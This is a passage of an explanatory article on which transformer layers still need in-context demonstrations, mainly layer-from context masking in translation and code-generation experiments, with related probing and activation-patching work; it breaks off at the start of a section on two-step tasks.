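# The Layer at Which Language Models Finish Recognizing an In-Context Task

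## What it means to recognize a task at a given layer

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought the term into wide use with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights that could translate, answer questions and unscramble words after a few worked examples in its input. One of their illustrations is a translation prompt. Shortened, it runs:

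```
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, one worked input-output example. "Cheese" is the query, the new input that the model must answer, and a capable model continues with "fromage". This shortened form omits the instruction "Translate English to French" that Brown and colleagues put at the top, so the model must infer from the two word pairs alone that the task is English-to-French translation. It must also translate "cheese". If those two jobs happen in different parts of the network, there should be some depth by which the model no longer needs the demonstrations and only the translating remains.

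### The prompt inside a transformer

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in several experiments on this question, has 32. A hidden state is the vector that represents one token position after a given layer.

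Most language models follow the transformer design, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in full. Each layer makes two additions to the hidden state at each position. An attention block computes one from the hidden states at that position and all earlier ones, and a feedforward block computes the other from that position alone. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything about "loutre de mer" that affects what the model writes after the last arrow must travel through attention.

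Attention blocks consist of several heads that work in parallel. At position *i*, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the hidden state there. (The name is unlucky: a query vector exists at every position and has no special tie to the query "cheese".) For every position *j* up to and including *i*, the head also has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, both computed from the hidden state at *j*. It compares the query vector with each key, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

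$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. Another matrix maps the result back to the size of a hidden state, and the layer adds it to the existing hidden state.

The model writes its answer one token at a time. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final arrow yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again at the new position. If the tokenizer splits "fromage" into two pieces, producing the word takes two rounds. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change between rounds, so the software stores them for each layer in the KV cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) distinguishes a prefill phase, in which the model processes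 the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache, from a decode phase, in which each new token adds its key and value and attends to everything before it. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) points out that prefill often accounts for most of the computation when prompts are long and answers are short. The depth question therefore has practical relevance, since prompts with many demonstrations are long.

The demonstrations remain available at every layer. Layer 32 of Llama 3.1 8B has keys and values for "menthe poivrée", just as layer 1 does, and its heads can attend to them. The training objective rewards good next-token predictions and doesn't penalize attending to the demonstrations repeatedly. A model could therefore keep comparing "cheese" with "peppermint" through its layers and settle the answer by analogy near the top. It could also extract something like "put this into French" by layer 5 and make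 no use of the examples after that. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer may well vary with the model and the task.

### The task recognition point

Sia, Mueller and Duh, in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models*, study this question in several models using layer-from context masking, which blocks all attention to chosen prompt tokens from a given layer to the last. To block a token, they add minus infinity (in practice, the lowest number the format allows) to its attention score before the softmax, which brings its weight to zero. The layers below the mask work as usual. If the model still does the task, whatever it needed from the demonstrations had already reached the hidden states of other tokens before the first masked layer.

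This suggests a definition. Let $S(\ell)$ be the model's score when the mask covers the demonstrations from layer $\ell$ to the last layer, and let $C$ be the ceiling performance, the score on the same prompts with nothing masked. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the loss one is willing to call negligible. The task recognition point is

$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : S(\ell) \ge C - \varepsilon\}$$

the smallest layer from which one can mask the demonstrations and stay within the tolerance of the ceiling. If it is 14, the last layer to read the demonstrations is layer 13.

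An invented example shows how much hangs on $\varepsilon$. Suppose a 32-layer model has a ceiling of 40 points on some translation test, and a researcher tries the mask from four layers:

| Mask starts at layer | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 14 | 39 |
| 20 | 40 |

The task recognition point among these four layers is layer 14 with a tolerance of 1 point and layer 20 with a tolerance of 0.5. Changing only the tolerance therefore moves it from 0.44 to 0.63 in relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. The steep part of the curve, between layers 8 and 14, is the same under either tolerance and is arguably the more robust finding.

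Sia and colleagues do not state a numerical tolerance. They look for the layer at which the curve flattens out near the ceiling, so their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on translation vary. One passage gives layers 13 to 15, while for English to French specifically, another gives layer 14 and a third gives layer 16. The curve is steep, so these differences of a layer or two matter little. On a curve that rises slowly towards its ceiling, the choice of tolerance could determine the result. The tolerance also has to be larger than the noise. Scores vary with the choice of demonstrations, which is why Sia and colleagues repeated each run with five random sets, and if the tolerance were smaller than that variation, the layer identified would depend partly on luck. Where the curve rises and falls, a careful definition would also require every later starting layer to pass.

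The definition compares scores with the ceiling rather than an absolute standard because, as Sia and colleagues note in passing, a model may recognize that the task is translation and still translate badly. A weak translator has a low ceiling, and the comparison shows only whether masking lowers its score below that ceiling.

### Two meanings of "task recognition"

In the masking studies, recognizing a task means locating one that the model can already do. Five sentence pairs cannot teach a model French, so they can only indicate which of its existing abilities the prompt calls for. Sia and colleagues chose translation and code generation partly because a model is unlikely to learn either from the patterns in a prompt. They call their view of in-context learning "task recognition" as opposed to "task learning", terms that were already in use.

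Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognizes patterns from its training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate the two in classification, where the model must attach one of a few labels to a text. In their usage, task recognition is whatever a model can do when it sees the inputs and the labels but not which label goes with which input. Film reviews together with the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment analysis, and knowledge from training does the rest. Formally, a model that relies on recognition alone satisfies

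$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

so breaking up the pairs does not alter its prediction. Task learning is the ability to pick up the mapping from inputs to labels from the pairs themselves.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels. They measured learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next, and removing every other hint of the task. Across 16 datasets and three families of models, accuracy with random labels beat chance even in the smallest models, but hardly rose with model size or more demonstrations. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, for example, beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols started low and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations.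 With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model did as well on arbitrary symbols as on the true labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later followed the two abilities through pre-training and found that they compete. Pan and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two is less firm than it looks in these experiments, because a large model may handle an arbitrary label by matching the pattern to a concept it already has, which would be a more advanced kind of recognition.

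Layer-from context masking cannot distinguish these two abilities. On a prompt with arbitrary symbols for labels, the curve would reach its ceiling only once the model had learned the mapping as well as recognized the kind of task, so the resulting "task recognition point" would include what Pan and colleagues call task learning. The masking results concern recognition only because of the tasks that researchers chose.

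Later disagreements stem partly from this difference. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) narrows recognition further, to identifying the set of possible labels. Its recognition heads favour the label words as a group over unrelated words, while its learning heads favour the correct label over the wrong ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest recognition heads sit at layer 26 on average and the strongest learning heads at layer 17. These results seem to contradict the masking results, mostly because the two define recognition differently. Under the masking definition, the model would learn a task nine layers before recognizing it, and recognize it some ten layers after Sia and colleagues found that it could do without the demonstrations. Under the narrower definition, recognition can happen late, since the model can wait until close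 to its output to favour "positive" and "negative" over other words. Some of the contradiction may still be real, because the deep recognition heads attend to the labels in the demonstrations, and a mask from layer 14 would cut them off from those labels. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses the term in another way, describing a "task recognition head" in a small trained model that identifies which of the model's training tasks a sequence came from.

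### Present, used, no longer needed

A statement such as "the model has the task by layer 14" can mean that the hidden states at that layer contain information about the task, that the model uses this information there, or that the model no longer needs the demonstrations after that layer. Each claim requires a different kind of experiment to test.

Researchers test for presence by training a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, to tell a translation prompt from, say, an antonym prompt. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models long sequences of unrelated words generated by a random walk on a hidden grid or line. The hidden states came to mirror the layout, with neighbouring words close together. The models reliably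 chose a valid next word when they had to continue the walk immediately, but struggled when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, even though the layout was just as clear in their hidden states. Lepori and colleagues call such information inert. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a clearer case in models trained on nested brackets. Probes could recover three variables from the hidden states, but erasing two of them barely affected performance, while blocking the attention link that carried the third destroyed performance.

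To show that a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they do this by copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. A hidden state that makes a model do a task without any demonstrations is called a task vector. Probing and patching can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching middle-layer states changes the answer even though a probe recovers little of the count from them. In the final layer, a probe recovers the count easily, but patching no longer affects the answer.

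Masking tests whether the model still needs the demonstrations from a given layer onward. If a model fails without demonstrations but reaches its ceiling when the mask starts at layer 14, the task information must have been present by then, in usable form, somewhere outside the demonstrations. In an ordinary run, layers 14 to 32 may still read the demonstrations even though the model could do without them. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found this kind of redundancy in a 64-layer coding model. They identified 122 attention heads that carry the next programming step from the prompt's task description. These heads suffice, because the model still wrote the right code when almost every other head above layer 19 lost access to the description of that step. The model also did well when the researchers cut off those 122 heads instead, because other heads took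 over. Performance fell sharply only when they cut off 250 heads.

A mask can also make the measured task recognition point too deep. Attention weights must sum to one, and heads that find no relevant token tend to put their weight on punctuation and separators. If those tokens are in the demonstrations, masking them shifts the weight to other tokens, which may lower the score for reasons unrelated to the task.

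"No longer needed" is a claim about depth, not time. When the demonstrations are masked from layer 14 onward, each new token can still attend to them in layers 1 to 13. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that models rely on this kind of rereading. In their coding model, the current step becomes readable only after layer 40. Information passed from one token to the next moves up at least one layer each time, so the model would run out of layers after passing the step along for 24 tokens, yet it keeps to the step for well over 30. When they replaced the task description's stored keys and values in 250 heads with those of another description partway through a program, the model switched to the other description's next step about 94% of the time. Their prompts state the task in words and give no demonstrations. With prompts that do contain examples, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations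 in language models* (2025) likewise found that the task state can fade and reactivate from one token to the next. A model that doesn't need "sea otter => loutre de mer" from layer 14 onward may still need it in the earlier layers for every token it generates, so the KV cache for those layers has to stay.

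## Blocking attention to the demonstrations in translation

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) first described layer-from context masking in a March 2024 preprint, and a revised version with newer models appeared at NeurIPS later that year. Their experiments measure how far up the network a model must attend to a handful of sentence pairs before it can translate a new sentence without them.

### One prompt under the mask

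A cut-down prompt in their format, with a single invented demonstration, looks like this:

```
Q: The shop is open. A: Le magasin est ouvert. Q: The train is late. A:
```

A model that has picked up the task continues with something like "Le train est en retard." Call the token positions from the first "Q:" to "ouvert." the set $U$. To mask from layer $\ell$, one adds a term $m_j$ to the attention scores in layer $\ell$ and in every layer above it:

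$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + m_j\right), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j \in U \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the mask starts at layer 14 of a 32-layer model, layers 1 to 13 work as usual. In those layers, the words "The train is late" and the final "A:" can attend to "Le magasin est ouvert", and any information this adds to their hidden states stays there.

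The mask applies to every head in layers 14 to 32. Suppose that one of these heads, at the final "A:", would have put 0.5 of its attention weight on the demonstration, 0.3 on the query and 0.2 on the "A:" itself. The mask sets the demonstration's scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. After the model produces its first token, perhaps "Le", it runs again at the new position. Layers 1 to 13 can attend to the demonstration again from there, but layers 14 to 32 can attend only to the query, the "A:" and "Le".

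Once the model has translated all the test sentences this way, the experimenter scores the translations, moves the start of the mask to layer 15 and repeats the process. A full curve for a 32-layer model takes 32 rounds, or 160 with the five sets of demonstrations that Sia and colleagues drew at random.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when an instruction such as "Translate from English to French" opens the prompt, its hidden states are the same whatever demonstrations follow. Outside the demonstrations, only later tokens can carry information from them. These are the query, the last "A:", and the words of the translation as the model generates them.

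### Models, sentences and scores

The NeurIPS version reports translation experiments on four models. GPT-Neo 2.7B has 32 layers, and its training text was about 98% English but included the proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages. BLOOM 3B has 30 layers and was deliberately trained on 46 languages. Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests, each have 32 layers. Sia and colleagues knew of no sentence-by-sentence translation data in any of the models' training sets.

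The main experiments translate between English and French in both directions, using test sentences from FLORES, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. Each prompt has five demonstrations from the FLORES development set. An appendix adds English and Portuguese for GPT-Neo and BLOOM, and the curves are nearly identical. French and Portuguese are closely related, so adding Portuguese extends the result less than adding a language like Japanese or Swahili would have.

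BLEU, the score they used, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Let $p_n$ be the fraction of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, *c* the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. Then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min\!\left(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The middle factor penalizes output that is too short. A perfect match scores 100, but good translations often score far less because a sentence can be translated correctly in many ways.

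The preprint's appendix lists scores for some GPT-Neo outputs on a single sentence about birds that still resemble dinosaurs. A French version that was correct except for the spelling of "dinosaure" scored 88.4, while a copy of the English sentence scored 2.7. Another output began correctly and then drifted into saying that there are many things "que je ne comprends pas" (that I don't understand), but it still scored 35.8 because the opening words matched. A score close to zero is therefore a fairly reliable sign that the model has not translated. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret because they can come from mediocre translations throughout or from a mixture of good translations and plain copies.

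The neutral markers "Q:" and "A:" are important because language labels can prompt translation on their own. In an early trial, Sia and colleagues found that the labels "English:" and "French:" were enough for the Llama models to translate without any instruction or demonstration. With such labels next to the query, masking the demonstrations from layer 1 might have barely reduced performance, and the curve would have shown nothing about the demonstrations. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests why the labels have this effect, as it finds that some heads that matter for translation attend mainly to language names and to structural cues such as colons. The neutral markers keep the colons but remove the language names, so they don't indicate that the answer should be in French.

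### What the mask covers

Sia and colleagues ran the experiment under five conditions, which differ in what the prompt contains and which parts of it the upper layers can still attend to.

| Instruction | Demonstrations | Query | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Masked | Readable | Task information from the demonstrations alone |
| Readable | Masked | Readable | Whether a readable instruction makes up for the loss |
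| Masked | Masked | Readable | All task information cut off together |
| Readable | Readable | Masked | Control: the sentence to translate cut off instead |
| Masked | Masked | Masked | Control: the whole input cut off |

The first condition is the cleanest test of in-context learning from examples. If the mask starts at layer 1, the model receives only an English sentence between "Q:" and "A:", and it scores close to zero because it continues in English.

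The smaller models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, score almost zero when the prompt has an instruction, such as "Translate from English to French", but no demonstrations. When the mask covers both the instruction and the demonstrations, their curves look much the same as they do without an instruction. If the instruction stays unmasked, they reach the ceiling with fewer layers of access to the demonstrations. Sia and colleagues take this to mean that the model combines the instruction with partly processed demonstrations.

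When the mask starts at an early layer, the instruction-tuned Llama scores higher if the instruction is left unmasked, as expected from a model trained to follow requests. But its curve levels off at about the same layer as the untuned Llama's. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model better at using instructions without changing the layer at which it finishes using the examples.

### Where the scores level off

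| Model and direction | Layers | Score levels off near layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | 25 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English to French | 32 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French to English | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |

All four models reach their ceiling well before the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, half or more of the network can run without access to the demonstrations with little or no loss in translation quality. GPT-Neo reaches its ceiling later, more than three-quarters of the way up. Since the experiment covers only three model families and GPT-Neo is an exception, "the middle layers" describes BLOOM and Llama rather than a general rule.

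For Llama, the table uses the figures for each translation direction rather than the layer 14 that Sia and colleagues give in their abstract or the range of 13 to 15 in their main results. Both of those overall figures were already in the March preprint, which used an older Llama with 7 billion parameters. The figures for each direction changed between the two versions of the paper, from 18 to 16 for translation into French and from 14 to 13 for translation into English, so they are probably the better guide to Llama 3.1.

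GPT-Neo is less of an outlier if one looks at the shape of its curve instead of the start of its plateau. Sia and colleagues place most of its large jumps around layers 10 to 15, or 0.31 to 0.47 in relative depth. The model thus gets much of what it needs from the demonstrations at about the same relative depth as the other models, then gains a little more over another ten layers. A looser tolerance for where the plateau starts would put its task recognition point several layers earlier. It is unclear what information GPT-Neo still uses from the demonstrations in those later layers. It could be weak evidence about the target language, or details of style and vocabulary that improve a translation without defining the task.

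Sia and colleagues couldn't explain why the models differ. Size doesn't explain it, since BLOOM is about as large as GPT-Neo but behaves more like Llama. No obvious feature of the architecture explains it either. They suspect the training data or something about the course of training.

Adding demonstrations barely changes the depth at which the model finishes recognizing the task. Sia and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for GPT-Neo and BLOOM on English to French translation. The scores changed somewhat when the mask began in the middle layers, but the plateau began at the same layer each time. This makes sense because an attention head reads all the demonstrations in parallel, so a fifth example doesn't need an extra layer. The result also fits the view that the examples select an ability the model already has, since one clear example may be enough for that. Lasnier, Zebaze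 and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Translation Heads*. They used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry translation information in newer models, with the same "Q:" and "A:" prompts and FLORES sentences. The heads were much the same with one demonstration as with more.

### Translating into and out of English

In all the models, the mask can start at an earlier layer for translation into English than for translation out of English. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap is about three layers. Sia and colleagues attribute the gap to the dominance of English in the training data, which sounds plausible but doesn't explain what the extra layers do.

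Lasnier and colleagues offer a likely answer. They split translation into two parts, writing in the right language and preserving the meaning, and built a corrupted prompt for each. To isolate the language, they replaced the translations in the demonstrations with correct translations into other languages. To isolate the meaning, they replaced them with unrelated sentences in the right language. They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output on intact prompts. The heads that restored the correct next word formed two small groups with little overlap. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, fewer than 1% of all heads had a clear effect.

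When Lasnier and colleagues switched off 1% of the heads that signal the language, translation out of English collapsed, and the model mixed several languages within one sentence. Translation into English declined more gradually because the model kept writing English. English is the default, so translation into French requires a signal strong enough to override it. If that signal takes a few more layers of attention to build up, the curve for French will rise later, even if the model recognizes equally early that the output should mean the same as the input.

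The same work allows a rough check on the depth. Two earlier studies of translation had identified heads in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and Lasnier and colleagues sorted these into language heads and meaning heads. For English to Chinese, four of the language heads are at layers 12, 14, 16 and 30, and three of the meaning heads are at layers 9, 12 and 12. Most of these are at or before the layer where the masking curves for Llama models level off. The head at layer 30 fits less well. It may read the language from the query tokens or the words already written, which the mask doesn't block, or it may be one of several heads that can perform the same function.

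### The jump and the three phases

The score climbs very fast between the flat bottom and flat top of the curve. In Llama 3.1, it rises from almost nothing to almost the ceiling within a few layers. Sia and colleagues call these layers critical and attribute more than 80% of the ceiling performance to them. In the preprint, single steps of the mask changed the score by over 20 BLEU points.

They divide the curve into three phases. In the first, the score stays near zero as the mask moves up layer by layer. In the second, each further layer of access to the demonstrations improves the score greatly. In the third, more access brings little or no benefit. They interpret this to mean that the demonstrations don't influence the model's choice of task during the first phase, that the model locates the task during the second, and that it has fully recognized the task by the third.

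The data do not fully support the account of the first phase. A score near zero shows that the model could not translate with what it had read before attention was blocked, but it may still have read something. If the hidden states already lean slightly towards French at layer 8 but English remains the more likely continuation, the model writes English and BLEU stays near zero. The score would jump once French became more likely than English, even if the evidence had built up evenly through the layers. A measure inside the model, such as the probability of the correct first word at each starting layer, would show whether the change is as sudden as it looks on the BLEU curve.

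Each score is an average, so it can hide differences between sentences. In a related test on BLOOM in the preprint, the average dropped because the model failed to translate 40 to 50% of the sentences, which scored below 5, while it still translated others. If the masking curves behave the same way, a score halfway up the slope means that the model translates some sentences and copies the rest. The task recognition point would then vary from sentence to sentence, and a steeper slope would mean that these points are closer together.

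### Removing attention from one layer at a time

Layer-from context masking blocks attention to one part of the prompt in many layers. Sia and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they removed all attention from a single layer. The feedforward block of layer *j* then works directly on the output of layer *j* − 1, and no information passes between tokens in layer *j*. If the score falls sharply, the layer is critical in a second sense, which is that the rest of the model can't make up for the loss of that layer's attention.

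On English to French, the older Llama's performance dipped around layers 15 to 18, exactly where its masking curve had climbed. The NeurIPS appendix reports the same dip and labels the model Llama 2 7B, so there is no matching result for Llama 3.1. GPT-Neo's performance fell most around layers 10 to 15, again in the steep part of its curve, and removing any one later layer had little effect. For example, given an instruction and no demonstrations, GPT-Neo copied two sample sentences in English with layer 14's attention removed, but translated both with layer 16's removed.

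Sia and colleagues regard this as support for the idea that these layers locate the task. This support is limited because the test cuts every link between tokens in the tested layer, including links to the sentence to be translated. A layer can therefore be critical because it carries over the meaning of that sentence. Their results for GPT-Neo also show that removing attention can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to the examples. Removing it in one of layers 4 to 8 hurt the model when it was given only an instruction, but not when it was given five demonstrations, and they conclude that those layers are not involved in processing the examples.

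The two tests also disagree in places. BLOOM could do without the demonstrations from somewhere between layers 15 and 20, but it could lose single layers safely only from about layer 26. Its upper layers may still retrieve words from the query after the model has recognized the task. GPT-Neo could lose single layers safely from layer 15, but the demonstrations kept helping until layer 25. Several of its layers may read the same information from the demonstrations, so the model can lose any one of them but not all of them together.

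### Do the upper layers read anything?

The plateau might occur because the upper layers of a language model make little use of any earlier token, including those in the demonstrations. If so, the result has nothing to do with recognizing a task.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, support this explanation. In models with 32 layers, they replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens with random vectors after some layer *k*, so that the layers above had nothing meaningful to attend to. On questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", accuracy did not change when they did this in roughly the top 30% of the layers. They also replaced the hidden states of "Italy" with those of "France". The model answered "Paris" when they did this below the top third of the network, but the swap had no effect in the top third. They conclude that a model first gathers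 information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally.

But the results vary a good deal with the task. On a reading test that requires finding an answer in a paragraph, Llama 2 7B tolerated the random vectors from layers 25 to 27, while Mistral 7B and Yi 6B never fully recovered. On simple sums, skipping attention from any layer onward reduced a mathematics model's performance to chance.

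The controls in the translation experiments address the same worry more directly. In the preprint, Sia and colleagues masked the entire input from a given layer onward, leaving only the words the model had already generated. All the models needed the input to a much greater depth than they needed the demonstrations, and GPT-Neo and the older Llama never recovered their normal scores. In the NeurIPS version, masking only the query produced a curve that rises much later and more slowly than the one for the demonstrations, often levelling off just a few layers from the end. Llama 3.1 also reaches a point where it no longer needs the query, but this effect is much weaker in GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

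Over a wide band of layers, the model still needs the source sentence but no longer needs the examples. In Llama 3.1, that band starts at layer 13 or 16 and extends far into the upper half. The deflationary explanation can't account for this, because the upper layers clearly attend to earlier tokens. It remains reasonable for the last few layers, where the models need little from any earlier tokens.

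The controls are less informative about GPT-Neo's long tail. Sia and colleagues always blocked attention in the upper layers and left the lower ones open. They didn't test the reverse, which would show whether a model can still use the demonstrations when only its upper layers can attend to them. *METER* (2026) reports a similar test on a causal reasoning task. Blocking attention from the answer options to the evidence in layers 1 to 24 of Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy from 0.827 to 0.579, even though the layers above could still attend to the evidence. For that task at least, late access did not make up for early access. Evidence for a multiple-choice question differs from demonstrations of a task, however, so the result only suggests that the same may hold for demonstrations.

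### Words already written as a clue

The mask hides the demonstrations from the upper layers, but not their effects on later tokens. The method depends on the query and the final "A:" absorbing something from the demonstrations in the lower layers, but it is not meant to let the model infer the task from its own translation. Once the model has written "Le train", every later token can attend to those two words in every layer. French text after an English sentence strongly suggests that the task is to translate into French, and it may replace much of what the demonstrations provided.

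This argument is based on the experiment's design, and Sia and colleagues report no test of it. Their control that masks the whole input deliberately lets the model attend to the words it has already written. If the argument is right, a curve based on whole sentences mostly measures how many layers must attend to the demonstrations for the first word or two to come out in French. Later words would need the demonstrations less because they follow French words, so the measured task recognition point would be too shallow for those words translated in isolation. The effect could also contribute to the steep jump. Whether the model continues in French or copies the English source depends partly on the language of the first word, so a small change in the hidden states can move the score from 2 BLEU points to 80.

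Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, come closest to a test. They trained small transformers on interleaved sequences of vectors, each with its own hidden rule and label. When a label reappeared, the model had to resume that label's sequence. The first prediction after the label relied on it, so inserting the wrong label made the model resume the wrong sequence. From the second prediction onward, the wrong label made almost no difference, because the model inferred the rule from the value it had just been given.

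In a further experiment, Daniels and colleagues arranged the sequences so that the first value fitted all of them and only the label could identify the rule. The error on the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, although the label was still present. Starting a task and continuing it evidently used different mechanisms, and the researchers found separate circuits for the two. They then looked for the same pattern in OLMo, an open language model with published training checkpoints, on a translation task with demonstrations. During training, the model learned to continue a translation well before it learned to begin one.

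Other evidence shows that text in the target language is a powerful cue. In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) asked a GPT-3 model to translate English into German without demonstrations. When they added a random, unrelated German sentence to the prompt, an automatic estimate of translation quality rose from 32.3 to 36.1, even though the prompt already named both languages.

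The words already written in the translation probably don't replace the demonstrations entirely. Lasnier and colleagues looked for important heads at several points in the translation, both before the first word and after some correct words. In Gemma 3 4B, mostly the same heads ranked highest each time, so information from the demonstrations still made a difference partway through a sentence. To measure how much the written words contribute in the masking experiment, one could score each position of the translation separately, or supply the first French words and check whether the curve moves to lower layers.

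### What has been recognized, and where it is

Studies of demonstrations in translation cast doubt on the idea that a model recognizes a task all at once. Raunak and colleagues found that scrambling the word order of the English sentences in the demonstrations had almost no effect on the translations, while scrambling the German sentences made them much worse. With one GPT-3.5 model, the estimated quality was 34.2 with intact demonstrations, 35.2 with scrambled English and 25.5 with scrambled German. Pairing each English sentence with the wrong German one also lowered quality when there were many demonstrations, so the correspondence mattered, but the German text mattered most. *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (2024) found that demonstrations from a different source language work about as well as those from the correct one, provided the target language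 is the same.

The masking curve for English to French may therefore largely reflect when the model has settled on French. A model that writes French but doesn't translate the source would also score close to zero, so BLEU can't separate that failure from writing in the wrong language. Lasnier and colleagues used a language detector alongside BLEU. Adding one to the masking experiment would show whether the right language and the right meaning arrive at the same depth. It is quite possible that they arrive at different depths, since Lasnier and colleagues found that separate heads handle them.

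The method also doesn't show in what form the model stores the task. At layer 16 of Llama 3.1, the necessary information is somewhere among the query tokens and the final "A:", or will reach each new token from the lower layers as the model writes it. It could be concentrated in one vector at the "A:", spread over all the words of the query, or split into one component for French and another for sameness of meaning. All of these would produce the same curve, because the mask only removes access to the demonstrations. Masking the query doesn't distinguish them either, because it removes the sentence to be translated along with any task information its tokens have picked up. Testing whether a particular hidden state holds the task requires activation patching.

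## Blocking attention in code, two-step tasks and instructions

Even within translation, the layer at which a model no longer needs the demonstrations depends on the translation direction, and the language and the meaning may be settled at different depths. Other tasks fit the idea of a single recognition depth even less well. Sia and colleagues tested one of these, writing short Python programs.

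### Writing programs

The queries came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that each give a function's opening line and a description of what it should do. An answer counts as correct only if the program passes all of the problem's hidden tests. HumanEval has no training examples, so Sia and colleagues took the demonstrations from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. They plotted curves for two sizes of StarCoder2, an open model trained mostly on code, and for Llama 2 7B and its chat version.

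| Model | Layers | Sharp rise near layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 30 | 19 | 0.63 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 32 | 20–23 | 0.63–0.72 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | None (gradual rise) | – |

Sia and colleagues list StarCoder2 with 30 layers, which is right only for the 3B model. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the paper that introduced the models, lists 32 layers for the 7B model, as does the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. Dividing by 30 would have put the 7B model's rise at 0.67 to 0.77.

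StarCoder2 finishes using the demonstrations later on code than Llama 3.1 does on translation, where the curves level off at 0.41 to 0.50. The gap could come from the models rather than from code taking longer to recognize. Sia and colleagues didn't run StarCoder2 on translation, and they show no code curve for Llama 3.1, although their description of the set-up lists its instruction-tuned version.

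Llama 2 is the only model with curves for both translation and code. Its translation score jumps within a few layers, while its code score climbs gradually. Sia and colleagues think that a sharp rise appears only on tasks the model performs fluently, and Llama 2 codes poorly. That may be right, but a low maximum score also makes a sharp rise hard to see. If a model solves only 20 of the 164 problems at its best, its score can rise by only about 12 percentage points, and a few problems gained or lost at each layer could make a sharp rise look gradual. The measure also gives no credit for recognizing the task, so a model that writes Python with one bug scores the same as a model that writes an essay instead of code.

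StarCoder2 does well with the demonstrations masked, provided that it can still attend to the instruction "Write a program for the following task:". Sia and colleagues found that the instruction and query together give the model enough information, even though StarCoder2 has had no instruction tuning. Python makes up so much of its training text that it tends to produce Python anyway. The task recognition point, as defined, would fall at a very early layer in this condition because the demonstrations add little. The sharp rise at layer 19 or later appears only when the instruction is absent or also masked.

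The demonstrations' contribution is less clear in that case. Without examples, a description of a program could lead into an explanation, a discussion or more descriptions, so the examples may mostly establish that a finished function should come next. If so, the curve for StarCoder2 measures how many layers the model needs to identify the kind of text to produce, much as the translation curve may measure how many it needs to identify French as the output language.

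### Fast, slow, Slow

Translation and programming both have parts, but nobody can list them with confidence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, got around this by building tasks from two known steps. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the steps and *x* is the query, the correct answer is

$$y = s_2(s_1(x))$$

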